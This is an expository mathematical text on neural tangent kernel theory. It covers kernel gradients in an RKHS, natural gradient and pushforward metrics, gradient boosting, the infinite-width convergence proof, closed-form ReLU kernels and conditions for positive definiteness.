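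The $L^2$ space of the data ignores predictions between the training inputs. Replacing the finite average with an integral over a continuous range of inputs would include them, but the training cost would then have no gradient. Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022) show in *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient* that the gradient would have to be a sum of Dirac delta functions, infinitely narrow spikes at the training inputs, which are not members of $L^2$. To see why this is a problem, let $h$ be a bump of height 1 centred on $x_i$ and make it narrower. Its $L^2$ norm shrinks to zero, and so does its inner product with any fixed $g$, yet $DC_f(h)$ stays at $c_i/N$. Bai and colleagues were surprised to find that the formal calculation with spikes still gives the right answer once they project it onto the functions that the network can reach. The formula for $J^*$ suggests why, since it uses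 only the values of the parameter derivatives at the training inputs, which are well defined.

### The gradient in the RKHS

In the RKHS of a fixed kernel $K$, evaluating $h$ at $x_i$ means taking its inner product with $K(\cdot, x_i)$. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
DC_f(h) &= \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, h(x_i) \\
&= \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \langle K(\cdot, x_i), h \rangle_K \\
&= \Big\langle \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, K(\cdot, x_i),\; h \Big\rangle_K .
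\end{aligned}$$

The function on the left of the last inner product is the gradient of $C$ in this space. It is also the kernel gradient, and training follows its negative. The Riesz representation theorem guarantees that a continuous linear map on a Hilbert space has exactly one such representative. The map here is continuous because $|h(x)|^2 \le K(x,x)\,\|h\|_K^2$. By the same inequality, a bump of height 1 at $x_i$ has a squared norm of at least $1/K(x_i, x_i)$ however narrow it is, so the difficulty with spikes disappears.

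The formula that distorts the gradient in $L^2$ is the exact gradient in the RKHS. Let $\iota$ be the inclusion map, which treats a function in the RKHS as a member of $L^2$. Its adjoint $\iota^*$ takes $g$ to $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i K(\cdot, x_i)\, g(x_i)$, so the RKHS gradient is $\iota^* d$. *An RKHS Perspective on Tree Ensembles* (Dagdoug, Dombry and Duchamps, 2025) uses the same factorisation for a kernel built from decision trees.

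The network function itself need not belong to the RKHS. At every moment its velocity is a combination of the functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$, and adding up the velocities gives

$$f_t - f_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i(t)\, K(\cdot, x_i), \qquad \alpha_i(t) = -\frac{1}{N} \int_0^t c_i(s)\, ds.$$

The difference $f_t - f_0$ lies in the RKHS, but $f_0$ itself need not. For example, the model $f(x) = \theta x + x^2$ has the tangent kernel $xx'$, whose RKHS contains only lines through the origin. Throughout training $f_t$ is a parabola, so it is never in the RKHS, although $f_t - f_0 = (\theta_t - \theta_0)x$ always is.

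Stated exactly, $h_t = f_t - f_0$ therefore starts at zero and follows the gradient flow of the cost $C(f_0 + h)$, which is convex in $h$ if $C$ is convex. With squared loss, this means fitting $h$ to the shifted targets $y_i - f_0(x_i)$. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this a "kernel method with an offset". In some of their experiments they removed the offset by giving each hidden neuron a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight. The twins' initial outputs then cancel at every input, but their weights can still move apart during training.

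### Length as parameter movement

For the linearised network, the first-order expansion around the initial parameters, the RKHS norm has a concrete meaning. The norm of a change $h$ is the length of the shortest parameter step that produces it:

$$\|h\|_K = \min \{\, \|v\| : Jv = h \,\}.$$

To prove this, split a step $v$ into a part $u$ in the span of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ and a part $z$ perpendicular to all of them. The part $z$ has no effect on any output of the linearised network, so dropping it leaves $h$ unchanged and makes the step shorter. If $u = \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$, then $h = \sum_i \alpha_i K(\cdot, x_i)$, and

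$$\|u\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j) = \|h\|_K^2.$$

The points $x_i$ may be any inputs here, not just the training inputs.

In the one-neuron model at $a = w = 1$, the slope of the linearised model changes by the sum of the two parameter changes. Adding 2 to $a$ alone raises the slope by 2 with a step of length 2. Adding 1 to each parameter has the same effect with a step of length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This is the shortest step that raises the slope by 2, and its length equals the RKHS norm of the line $2x$ under the kernel $2xx'$.

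Gradient descent on the linearised network automatically takes the shortest step. Each update is a combination of gradients at the training inputs, so the component $z$ never appears. Chizat and colleagues observe that the path never leaves the subspace perpendicular to the parameter directions that have no effect. The parameters are therefore always as close to their starting point as they can be while still representing the current function.

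Bai and colleagues proved that if the derivatives of the network function with respect to its individual parameters are linearly independent functions, they form an orthonormal basis of the tangent kernel's RKHS. Changing any one parameter of the linearised network by one unit then moves the function a distance of one in the RKHS norm.

### Derivatives use the kernel, functions use its inverse

The notation in Jacot and colleagues' paper invites a misreading at this point. They define a form with a subscript $K$ that averages over independent draws of two training inputs. For scalar outputs, its value on $d$ is

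$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} d(x_i)\, K(x_i, x_j)\, d(x_j).$$

This differs from the square of the RKHS norm, which looks similar and for which many authors use the same subscript. The numbers on either side of $K$ in the form above are the values of a function, whereas in the RKHS formula they are the coefficients $\alpha_i$ of an expansion. When the squared RKHS norm is written in terms of values, it contains the inverse of the Gram matrix $G$, assumed invertible. If $\mathbf{h} = G\alpha$ is the list of values of $h$ at the training inputs, then $\alpha^\top G \alpha = \mathbf{h}^\top G^{-1} \mathbf{h}$.

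| | Form of Jacot and colleagues | Squared RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on | derivatives $c$ of the cost | changes $h$ of the function |
| Formula on the training inputs | $\frac{1}{N^2}\, c^\top G\, c$ | $\mathbf{h}^\top G^{-1} \mathbf{h}$ |
| Meaning | speed at which the cost falls | squared length of the shortest parameter step |
| Effect of doubling $K$ | doubles | halves |

For the Gaussian kernel on the inputs 1 and 2, the eigenvalues of $G$ are about 1.61 and 0.39. The large eigenvalue corresponds to changes that are equal at the two inputs, and the small one to changes that are equal and opposite. A change of unit length in the list of values has squared RKHS norm 0.62 in the first direction and 2.54 in the second. When the list of derivatives has unit length, the cost falls at speed 0.40 in the first direction and 0.10 in the second. The flow makes faster progress in directions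 where a change of the same length has a smaller RKHS norm.

The squared RKHS norm of the kernel gradient equals Jacot and colleagues' form evaluated on $d$, and both equal the rate at which the cost falls.

Jacot and colleagues obtain the kernel gradient using a dual space instead of the RKHS norm. This space consists of all linear maps of the form $\mu = \langle d, \cdot \rangle$, where the inner product averages over the data. The derivative of the cost belongs to it because the derivative depends on a change $h$ only through the values of $h$ at the training inputs. Many functions $d$ represent the same $\mu$, since they need to agree only at those inputs.

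They then define a map $\Phi_K$ from the dual space back to functions. For each input $x$, it applies $\mu$ to the function $K(x, \cdot)$:

$$\Phi_K(\mu)(x) = \langle d, K(x, \cdot) \rangle = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x, x_i)\, d(x_i).$$

The function $\Phi_K(\mu)$ is defined at every input and does not depend on which $d$ represents $\mu$. The kernel gradient is $\Phi_K$ applied to the derivative of the cost, so it is determined even at inputs that the data seminorm ignores. By the calculation above, $\Phi_K(\mu)$ is also the Riesz representative of $\mu$ in the RKHS, so the dual-space construction and the RKHS give the same gradient.

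A similar distinction appears in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025), which studies products of weight matrices without nonlinearities. The paper defines an operator that turns derivatives of the cost into velocities of the product matrix, and measures the length of a velocity with the inverse of this operator. Derivatives and velocities are easy to confuse there because both are matrices of the same size.

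### An inner product that changes during training

In a finite network, the kernel $\Theta_t$ changes during training, and the RKHS inner product changes with it. At each moment, the function moves along the negative RKHS gradient for the current kernel. Chizat and colleagues describe this as a gradient flow in a time-dependent metric, which they call the pushforward metric because it comes from carrying the Euclidean metric on parameters forward to functions. In this metric, the length of a function's velocity is the smallest parameter speed that produces that velocity.

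In the one-neuron model, training on $x = 1$, $y = 3$ from $a = w = 1$ moves the parameters in a straight line to $a = w = \sqrt{3}$, a distance of 1.04. The linearised model's parameters move 1.41 for the same change of slope, because its kernel does not grow.

In geometry, an inner product that varies from point to point is called a Riemannian metric. This concept applies here only if the inner product at a function depends on the function alone. Tangent kernels generally violate this condition. For example, $a = 2$, $w = \frac{1}{2}$ and $a = w = 1$ give the same line but different kernels.

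Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, ask when one can remove the dependence on the parameters, allowing the metric to depend on the initial parameters as well as the current point. The one-neuron model meets their requirement. Since $\delta = a^2 - w^2$ is constant during training, the slope $s = aw$ satisfies

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4s^2}\; \frac{dC}{ds}.$$

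This is a Riemannian gradient flow in which a velocity $\dot s$ has squared length $\dot s^2 / \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4s^2}$. Two runs with different values of $\delta$ have different metrics at the same slope $s$.

Deep linear networks behave similarly. Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025), in *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, note that fully connected ones follow a Riemannian gradient flow on function space if the initial weights satisfy a balancedness condition, which for the one-neuron model means $\delta = 0$. They prove that linear convolutional networks on data with two or more dimensions follow such a flow from any initial weights, with a metric that depends on those weights. In one dimension, their result requires every convolution to have a stride greater than one. They extend the results to shallow ReLU networks. So training can be a gradient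 flow on functions even when the kernel changes, but the geometry is curved, unlike that of a Hilbert space.

A changing metric also weakens the convergence argument. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* that convergence is not guaranteed in general because $\Theta_t$ changes over time, even though the kernel is positive semidefinite at every moment. Chizat and colleagues give a sufficient condition for convergence. Suppose the cost is strongly convex with constant $m$, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $m$, and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant $M$. If the eigenvalues of $JJ^*$ never fall below some $\lambda > 0$, the distance to the minimum at time $t$ is at most $\sqrt{M/m}\; e^{-m\lambda t}$ times the initial distance. The kernel may change in any continuous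 way as long as this lower bound on the eigenvalues holds.

### Natural gradient descent

Gradient descent starts with a metric on parameters and pushes it forward to functions. Natural gradient descent, which Amari introduced in 1998, does the reverse. It starts with a way of measuring changes in the model's output and pulls it back to the parameters, so that a step $v$ has the length of the change $Jv$. With the $L^2$ norm on functions, steepest descent becomes

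$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -(J^*J)^{+} J^* d, \qquad \partial_t f = -J (J^*J)^{+} J^* d = -\Pi d,$$

where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse and $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection in $L^2$ onto the changes that the network can make.

Gradient flow multiplies the component of $d$ along each eigenvector of $JJ^*$ on the training inputs by the corresponding eigenvalue. Natural gradient flow leaves the components with positive eigenvalues unchanged and removes the rest. For a model with the Gaussian kernel and training inputs 1 and 2, the eigenvalues are 0.80 and 0.20. Gradient flow on the squared loss therefore reduces the average of the two errors about four times as fast as their difference, while natural gradient flow reduces both at the same rate.

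The kernel still affects predictions away from the data. If the prediction at input 1 is too high by 1 and the prediction at input 2 is correct, natural gradient flow lowers the first at speed 1 and does not change the second. Many parameter movements do this, and the pseudo-inverse selects the shortest. With the Gaussian kernel, that movement lowers the prediction at input 1.5 at a speed of about 0.55.

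Bai and colleagues favour the pulled-back metric because it does not depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. In the one-neuron model, natural gradient flow produces the same sequence of lines from $a = 10$, $w = 0.1$ as from $a = w = 1$, but ordinary gradient flow does not. They accept that the pushforward metric is useful when training stays close to the initial parameters. Their variant uses a Sobolev norm on functions, which takes derivatives into account and makes the function space an RKHS, so the gradient of the training loss exists. In preliminary tests with a VGG16 image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this variant reached about the same test performance as Amari's natural gradient but converged faster.

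### Gradient boosting

Gradient descent on functions is older than the tangent kernel. In 2001 Friedman introduced gradient boosting, which builds a predictor as a sum of decision trees. Each round computes the numbers $-c_i$, fits a small tree to them, and adds a fraction of that tree to the current predictor. A tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average of the $-c_i$ in each leaf. This average is the negative kernel gradient for the kernel

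$$K(x, x') = \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ share a leaf containing a fraction } p \text{ of the training inputs,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, if a leaf contains 4 of 20 training inputs, the kernel equals 5 within it, and $\frac{1}{20} \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, c_i$ is the mean of the four derivatives.

Dombry and Duchamps (2026), in *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow and infinitesimal gradient boosting*, study boosting in the limit where the fraction added in each round goes to zero while the number of rounds grows in proportion. With a suitable class of randomised trees, the randomness averages out and the predictor follows a differential equation in an RKHS. If the splits ignore the current errors, the averaged kernel is fixed and boosting has the same form as training with a frozen tangent kernel. Usually the algorithm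 chooses splits that separate large errors from small ones, so the kernel changes as the predictor improves. Dagdoug and colleagues show that the result is then a gradient flow on a Hilbert manifold, which is a curved space. The velocity in this limit depends only on the current predictor and the data, whereas in a neural network it generally also depends on which parameters produce the function.

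For the fixed-kernel flow, Dombry and Duchamps use the same Riesz argument to find the gradient. They prove that, for a bounded, continuous kernel and a smooth convex loss with bounded second derivative, the flow has exactly one solution, which exists for all time. For the squared loss and targets with finite variance, they also show that the predictor's path under the flow on $N$ random examples converges to its path under the population flow as $N$ grows, and that the difference, multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, approaches a Gaussian process. The analysis does not depend on where the kernel came from, so it also covers a frozen tangent kernel on a bounded set of inputs, once one subtracts the initial function from the targets.

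## Why does a wide random network have a predictable kernel?

A network's parameters start at random values, so its tangent kernel is random too. But the kernel at any pair of inputs is a sum over all the parameters, and a sum of many small independent terms varies little from one draw to the next. The law of large numbers applies directly to a model with independent random features. In a deep network the terms depend on one another, so the proof has to go through the layers one by one.

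### Averaging random features

Jacot and colleagues prepare their result with a linear model. Draw $P$ random functions $f^{(1)}, \dots, f^{(P)}$ independently from a distribution for which $\mathbb{E}[f^{(p)}(x) f^{(p)}(x')] = K(x, x')$, and train only the coefficients $\theta_p$ in

$$f_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{P}} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \theta_p\, f^{(p)}(x).$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta_p$ is $f^{(p)}(x)/\sqrt{P}$, so the tangent kernel is

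$$\frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} f^{(p)}(x)\, f^{(p)}(x').$$

The tangent kernel is an average of $P$ independent terms, each with mean $K(x, x')$, so it converges to $K(x, x')$ as $P$ grows. It does not depend on the coefficients $\theta_p$, so it stays constant during training. For example, let $f^{(p)}(x) = g_p x$ with standard Gaussian $g_p$. The tangent kernel is $x x'$ times the average of the $g_p^2$. This average has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/P}$, which is 0.1 for 200 features and 0.01 for 20,000.

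Similarly, the kernel of a network with one hidden layer is, as derived above, an average over $n$ neurons that are independent at initialisation. For ReLU without biases and an input $x$ of length one, $\Theta_0(x, x)$ has mean 1 at every width and standard deviation $\sqrt{3/n}$, or about 17% for 100 neurons and 1.7% for 10,000. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments with three hidden layers, the kernel varied less across ten random initialisations at width 10,000 than at width 500, while its mean was nearly the same.

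Unlike the linear model's kernel, a network's kernel can change during training, and in a deeper network the neurons within a layer are not independent.

### The NTK parametrisation

Let $L$ be the number of layers of weights, so that there are $L - 1$ hidden layers, and let $n_\ell$ be the width of layer $\ell$, with $n_0$ the input dimension. Jacot and colleagues define the network by

$$h^{(1)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} W^{(0)} x + \beta b^{(0)}, \qquad h^{(\ell+1)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}} W^{(\ell)} \sigma\big(h^{(\ell)}(x)\big) + \beta b^{(\ell)},$$

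and the output is $f_\theta = h^{(L)}$. All weights and biases start as independent standard Gaussian draws, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the biases. This is the NTK parametrisation.

As in the network with one hidden layer, the factor $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$ keeps the size of the outputs steady as the layers get wider. Without it, the variance of each sum would grow in proportion to the width, so making a layer 100 times wider would make the next layer's values ten times larger.

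The factor also controls the gradients. The derivative with respect to an output weight is a neuron's value divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so the squares of all $n$ such derivatives add up to order one. A weight between two hidden layers of width $n$ has a derivative of order $1/n$, but there are $n^2$ of these weights, so their squared derivatives also add up to order one. Every layer therefore still contributes an amount of order one to the kernel as the width grows, although the effect of any single weight vanishes.

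Other scalings can lose this balance. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, analyses a network with one hidden layer and no explicit width factor. The network's kernel grows in proportion to $n$. When the kernel is divided by $n$ and $n$ goes to infinity, only the term from the output weights remains, so the hidden weights contribute nothing to the change in the function.

### The theorem and its proof

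Jacot and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, if $\sigma$ is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), the empirical tangent kernel at initialisation converges in probability as the hidden layers widen. The limit is a deterministic kernel $\Theta_\infty^{(L)}(x, x')$ multiplied by the identity matrix, whose size is the number of outputs. Because the identity matrix is zero off the diagonal, an error in one output does not move the others in this limit, although it can in a finite network.

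To compute the limit, one first needs the covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ of the Gaussian process that each layer approaches. It starts from $\Sigma^{(1)}(x, x') = \frac{1}{n_0}\, x \cdot x' + \beta^2$ and satisfies

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big] + \beta^2, \qquad \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\dot\sigma(u)\,\dot\sigma(v)\big].$$

The pair $(u, v)$ is Gaussian with mean zero, variances $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x, x)$ and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x', x')$, and covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x, x')$. We call $\dot\Sigma$ the derivative covariance. The tangent kernel starts from $\Theta_\infty^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}$ and follows

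$$\Theta_\infty^{(\ell+1)}(x, x') = \Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}(x, x')\, \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x, x') + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x, x').$$

The proof is by induction on depth. With no hidden layer, the network is an affine function of its input and its kernel is exactly $\Sigma^{(1)}$, which is deterministic.

For the induction step, view a deeper network as a smaller network with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$, followed by the nonlinearity and a random weighted sum with weights $W_1, \dots, W_n$. Assume that, in the limit, the $h_i$ are independent Gaussian processes with covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, and that the smaller network's kernel is $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}$ times the identity. Given the values of the $h_i$, the new output is Gaussian with covariance

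$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(h_i(x))\, \sigma(h_i(x')) + \beta^2.$$

This average converges to $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x, x')$ by the law of large numbers. The limit does not depend on the particular values of the $h_i$, so the output is Gaussian even if we don't fix them.

The same average is the last layer's contribution to the tangent kernel, because the derivative of the output with respect to $W_i$ is $\sigma(h_i(x))/\sqrt{n}$. This gives the term $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ in the recursion.

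The parameters of the lower layers affect the output through the $h_i$. By the chain rule, they contribute

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_i W_j\, \dot\sigma(h_i(x))\, \dot\sigma(h_j(x'))\; \nabla h_i(x) \cdot \nabla h_j(x').$$

By the induction hypothesis, the last inner product tends to $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}(x, x')$ when $i = j$ and to zero otherwise. Only $n$ of the $n^2$ terms remain, and they form the average

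$$\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}(x, x') \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i^2\, \dot\sigma(h_i(x))\, \dot\sigma(h_i(x')).$$

Since $W_i^2$ has mean one and is independent of $h_i$, the average converges to $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x, x')$. For two different outputs, the product of the weights from neuron $i$ to each output replaces $W_i^2$. This product has mean zero, so the average converges to zero, which gives the off-diagonal zeros of the identity matrix.

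So $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ comes from training the last layer and $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)} \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ from training the layers below it. Training the last layer alone would leave only $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$, the covariance kernel known from the earlier work on Gaussian processes. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, call such networks "weakly-trained". They also write the recursion as a sum with one term for each layer of weights:

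$$\Theta_\infty^{(L)} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Sigma^{(\ell)}\, \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} \cdots \dot\Sigma^{(L)}.$$

In each term, $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ measures how similar the values entering the layer are for the two inputs, and the product of derivative covariances measures how similar the backpropagated derivatives are.

### The ReLU kernel in closed form

For ReLU the expectations have closed forms. For two inputs of length one at angle $\varphi$, in a network without biases or the factor $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, $\Sigma^{(1)} = \cos\varphi$. Standard Gaussian weights have the same distribution in every orthonormal basis, so we can choose a basis in which the inputs are $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi, 0, \dots, 0)$, as in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024). Only the first two coordinates of the weight vector $w$ then matter.

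The derivative of ReLU is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so $\dot\Sigma$ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Each input activates the neurons whose weights lie in a half-plane. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi - \varphi$, which gives $\dot\Sigma = (\pi - \varphi)/(2\pi)$. To find $\Sigma$, integrate the product $(w \cdot x)(w \cdot x')$ over this wedge in polar coordinates:

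$$\Sigma = \frac{\sin\varphi + (\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

The recursion then gives

$$\Theta_\infty = \cos\varphi \cdot \dot\Sigma + \Sigma = \frac{\sin\varphi + 2(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

Applying the recursion once more gives the kernel for two hidden layers.

| Angle | Hidden weights, $\cos\varphi \cdot \dot\Sigma$ | Output weights, $\Sigma$ | $\Theta_\infty$, one hidden layer | $\Theta_\infty$, two hidden layers |
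|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.304 | 0.471 | 0.338 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| 120° | −0.083 | 0.054 | −0.029 | 0.086 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |

With one hidden layer, training on an input does not change the prediction at the opposite input, because no neuron is active on both. When two inputs are 120 degrees apart, the kernel is slightly negative, so raising the prediction at one lowers it a little at the other. Neither is true with a second hidden layer. Opposite inputs still activate separate sets of neurons in the first layer, but each neuron in the second layer receives signals from both sets and can be active on both inputs.

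The values on the diagonal shrink with depth because each ReLU layer halves the mean square of its input. Arora and colleagues prevent this by doubling the variance in each layer. With one hidden layer, this doubles all the values in the table.

As depth increases, the values for different angles also move closer together relative to the diagonal. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that for ReLU networks with biases, the normalised Gram matrix converges at infinite depth to an invertible matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all equal. This limiting kernel assigns the same similarity to every pair of distinct inputs, so it would be of little use for generalising from one input to another.

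### Layers that widen together

In their 2018 proof, Jacot and colleagues took the widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the first hidden layer, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues did for Gaussian processes. This simplifies the proof, but the layers of real networks have comparable widths. Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold whenever the narrowest hidden layer becomes wide.

Arora and colleagues proved this for bias-free ReLU networks, with an explicit bound. For a network with $H$ hidden layers and two inputs of length at most one, the kernel value is within $(H+1)\varepsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if every hidden layer has a width of at least order

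$$\frac{H^6}{\varepsilon^4} \log\frac{H}{\delta}.$$

Under this bound, halving the error requires sixteen times the width. For one hidden layer, the standard deviation of $\sqrt{3/n}$ suggests that four times the width is enough, so the bound is probably loose. It does show that no layer has to be vastly wider than the next.

### Other architectures

The induction on depth also relies on each layer having its own weights. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and uses the same weight matrix at every step. Yang and Littwin (2021) point out in *Tensor Programs IIb* that it therefore makes no sense to send the widths of its layers to infinity one after another.

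*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) replaced the induction with a direct decomposition. For a matrix that the network uses several times, the kernel contains one term for each pair of uses. Each term is again a product of two inner products, one between values in the forward pass and one between backpropagated derivatives. It remains to show that each inner product, divided by the width, converges.

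Yang does this for many architectures by writing the forward and backward passes as a tensor program. This is a sequence of vectors, each produced either by multiplying an earlier vector by a random matrix or its transpose, or by applying a nonlinearity coordinate by coordinate. In a wide network, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, and Yang's "Master Theorem" gives rules for computing that distribution. The result covers convolutional and recurrent networks, attention, batch normalisation and combinations of them. Yang computed the limits for a recurrent network, a transformer and a ReLU network with batch normalisation, and confirmed them in simulations with widths from 64 to 8,192.

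Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix that the forward pass used, but researchers had long treated the two as independent in their calculations. Yang proved that this assumption gives the right kernel if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network.

He also gave an example where the shortcut fails. Suppose the first hidden layer is a vector of ones, the second squares its inputs, and the output is a plain average of the second layer. Up to scaling, the derivative of the output with respect to the first layer is $2W^\top W$ applied to the vector of ones. Its entries have mean 2, but replacing $W^\top$ with an independent copy would give mean 0. The two calculations agree again if the output weights are random with mean zero.

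Yang and Littwin later extended the theory from initialisation to training for the same architectures. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) proves that a deterministic limit also exists for networks that replace the stack of layers with a differential equation, if the nonlinearity is smooth enough.

Whether a limit exists can depend on how the network is scaled. With a single attention head, the kernel may fail to become deterministic. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) uses many independent heads, so the law of large numbers applies across them and the kernel becomes deterministic. It also avoids a stronger scaling from earlier work, under which the attention weights drop out of the kernel.

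Convergence also does not imply that practical networks are close to the limit. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) studies attention without its exponential function, because removing it makes the kernel tractable. Even this simplified form did not get close to its kernel limit at any practical width.

### When can the limiting kernel fit every labelling?

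Once the kernel is fixed, its Gram matrix $G$ on the training inputs determines which targets training can reach. An error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero never changes. If $G$ is invertible, the residuals under squared loss go to zero for any set of targets, at speeds that depend on the eigenvalues. Here we call the kernel positive definite if $G$ is invertible for every finite set of distinct inputs.

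Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and $\sigma$ is Lipschitz and not a polynomial. They first reduce the problem to a single hidden layer. The product $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)} \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is positive semidefinite, because entrywise products of positive semidefinite matrices are too. It is therefore enough to show that $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is positive definite. For any coefficients $c_i$,

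$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i c_i\, \sigma(g(x_i))\Big)^2\Big] + \beta^2 \Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2,$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian process with covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. If $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ is positive definite, the values $g(x_i)$ can vary independently, and the right-hand side is zero only if every $c_i$ is zero. Positive definiteness thus passes from each layer to the next, and only $\Sigma^{(2)}$ remains to be checked.

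On the sphere, $g(x)$ has the same variance at every input, and one can rescale $\sigma$ to make that variance one. Now expand the rescaled function as $\sum_k a_k H_k$ in the Hermite polynomials $H_k$, which are orthonormal under the standard Gaussian distribution. If $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, then $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)] = \sum_k a_k^2 \rho^k$. Hence

$$\Sigma^{(2)}(x, x') = \beta^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} a_k^2 \left( \frac{x \cdot x' + n_0 \beta^2}{1 + n_0 \beta^2} \right)^k.$$

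Because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, infinitely many of the $a_k$ are nonzero.

The last step uses a criterion that goes back to Schoenberg. A power series in $x \cdot x'$ is positive definite on spheres of every dimension if and only if infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. Both are necessary because an even power takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$, while an odd power takes opposite values. When $\beta > 0$, expanding the $k$-th term produces every power of $x \cdot x'$ up to $k$, so the criterion holds.

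### Why biases matter

Without biases, the $k$-th term contains only the $k$-th power of $\cos\varphi$, and ReLU fails the test. ReLU's only odd Hermite term is the linear one, because $\max(0, u) = \frac{1}{2}u + \frac{1}{2}|u|$, so the one-hidden-layer kernel above equals $\frac{1}{2}\cos\varphi$ plus an even function of $\cos\varphi$.

A regular hexagon on the unit circle shows the consequence. Give its corners alternating targets $+1$ and $-1$. Applying the Gram matrix to this list of targets gives, at each corner, plus or minus

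$$\Theta_\infty(0°) - 2\,\Theta_\infty(60°) + 2\,\Theta_\infty(120°) - \Theta_\infty(180°) = 0.$$

The kernel flow cannot reduce an error with this pattern. No bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit these targets, whatever its width. For such a network, $f(x) - f(-x)$ is a linear function of $x$. To fit the targets, it would have to equal 2 at three corners whose position vectors add up to zero, which is impossible. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) gives a general version of this argument for data made of opposite pairs that outnumber the input dimensions. A second hidden layer would remove the problem for the hexagon, where the same sum is then about 0.167.

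For distinct inputs on the unit sphere, the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue can fail to be positive only if two inputs are exactly opposite. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) shows this with a short argument. If no two inputs are equal or opposite, all inner products between different inputs are smaller than one in absolute value. Raising each inner product to a high enough power makes these negligible and leaves the diagonal at one, so the resulting matrix is invertible. For 100 inputs with inner products of at most 0.9 in absolute value, the 44th power is enough. That power has a coefficient of only about 0.0005 in the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, so the argument guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue is positive but not that it is large.

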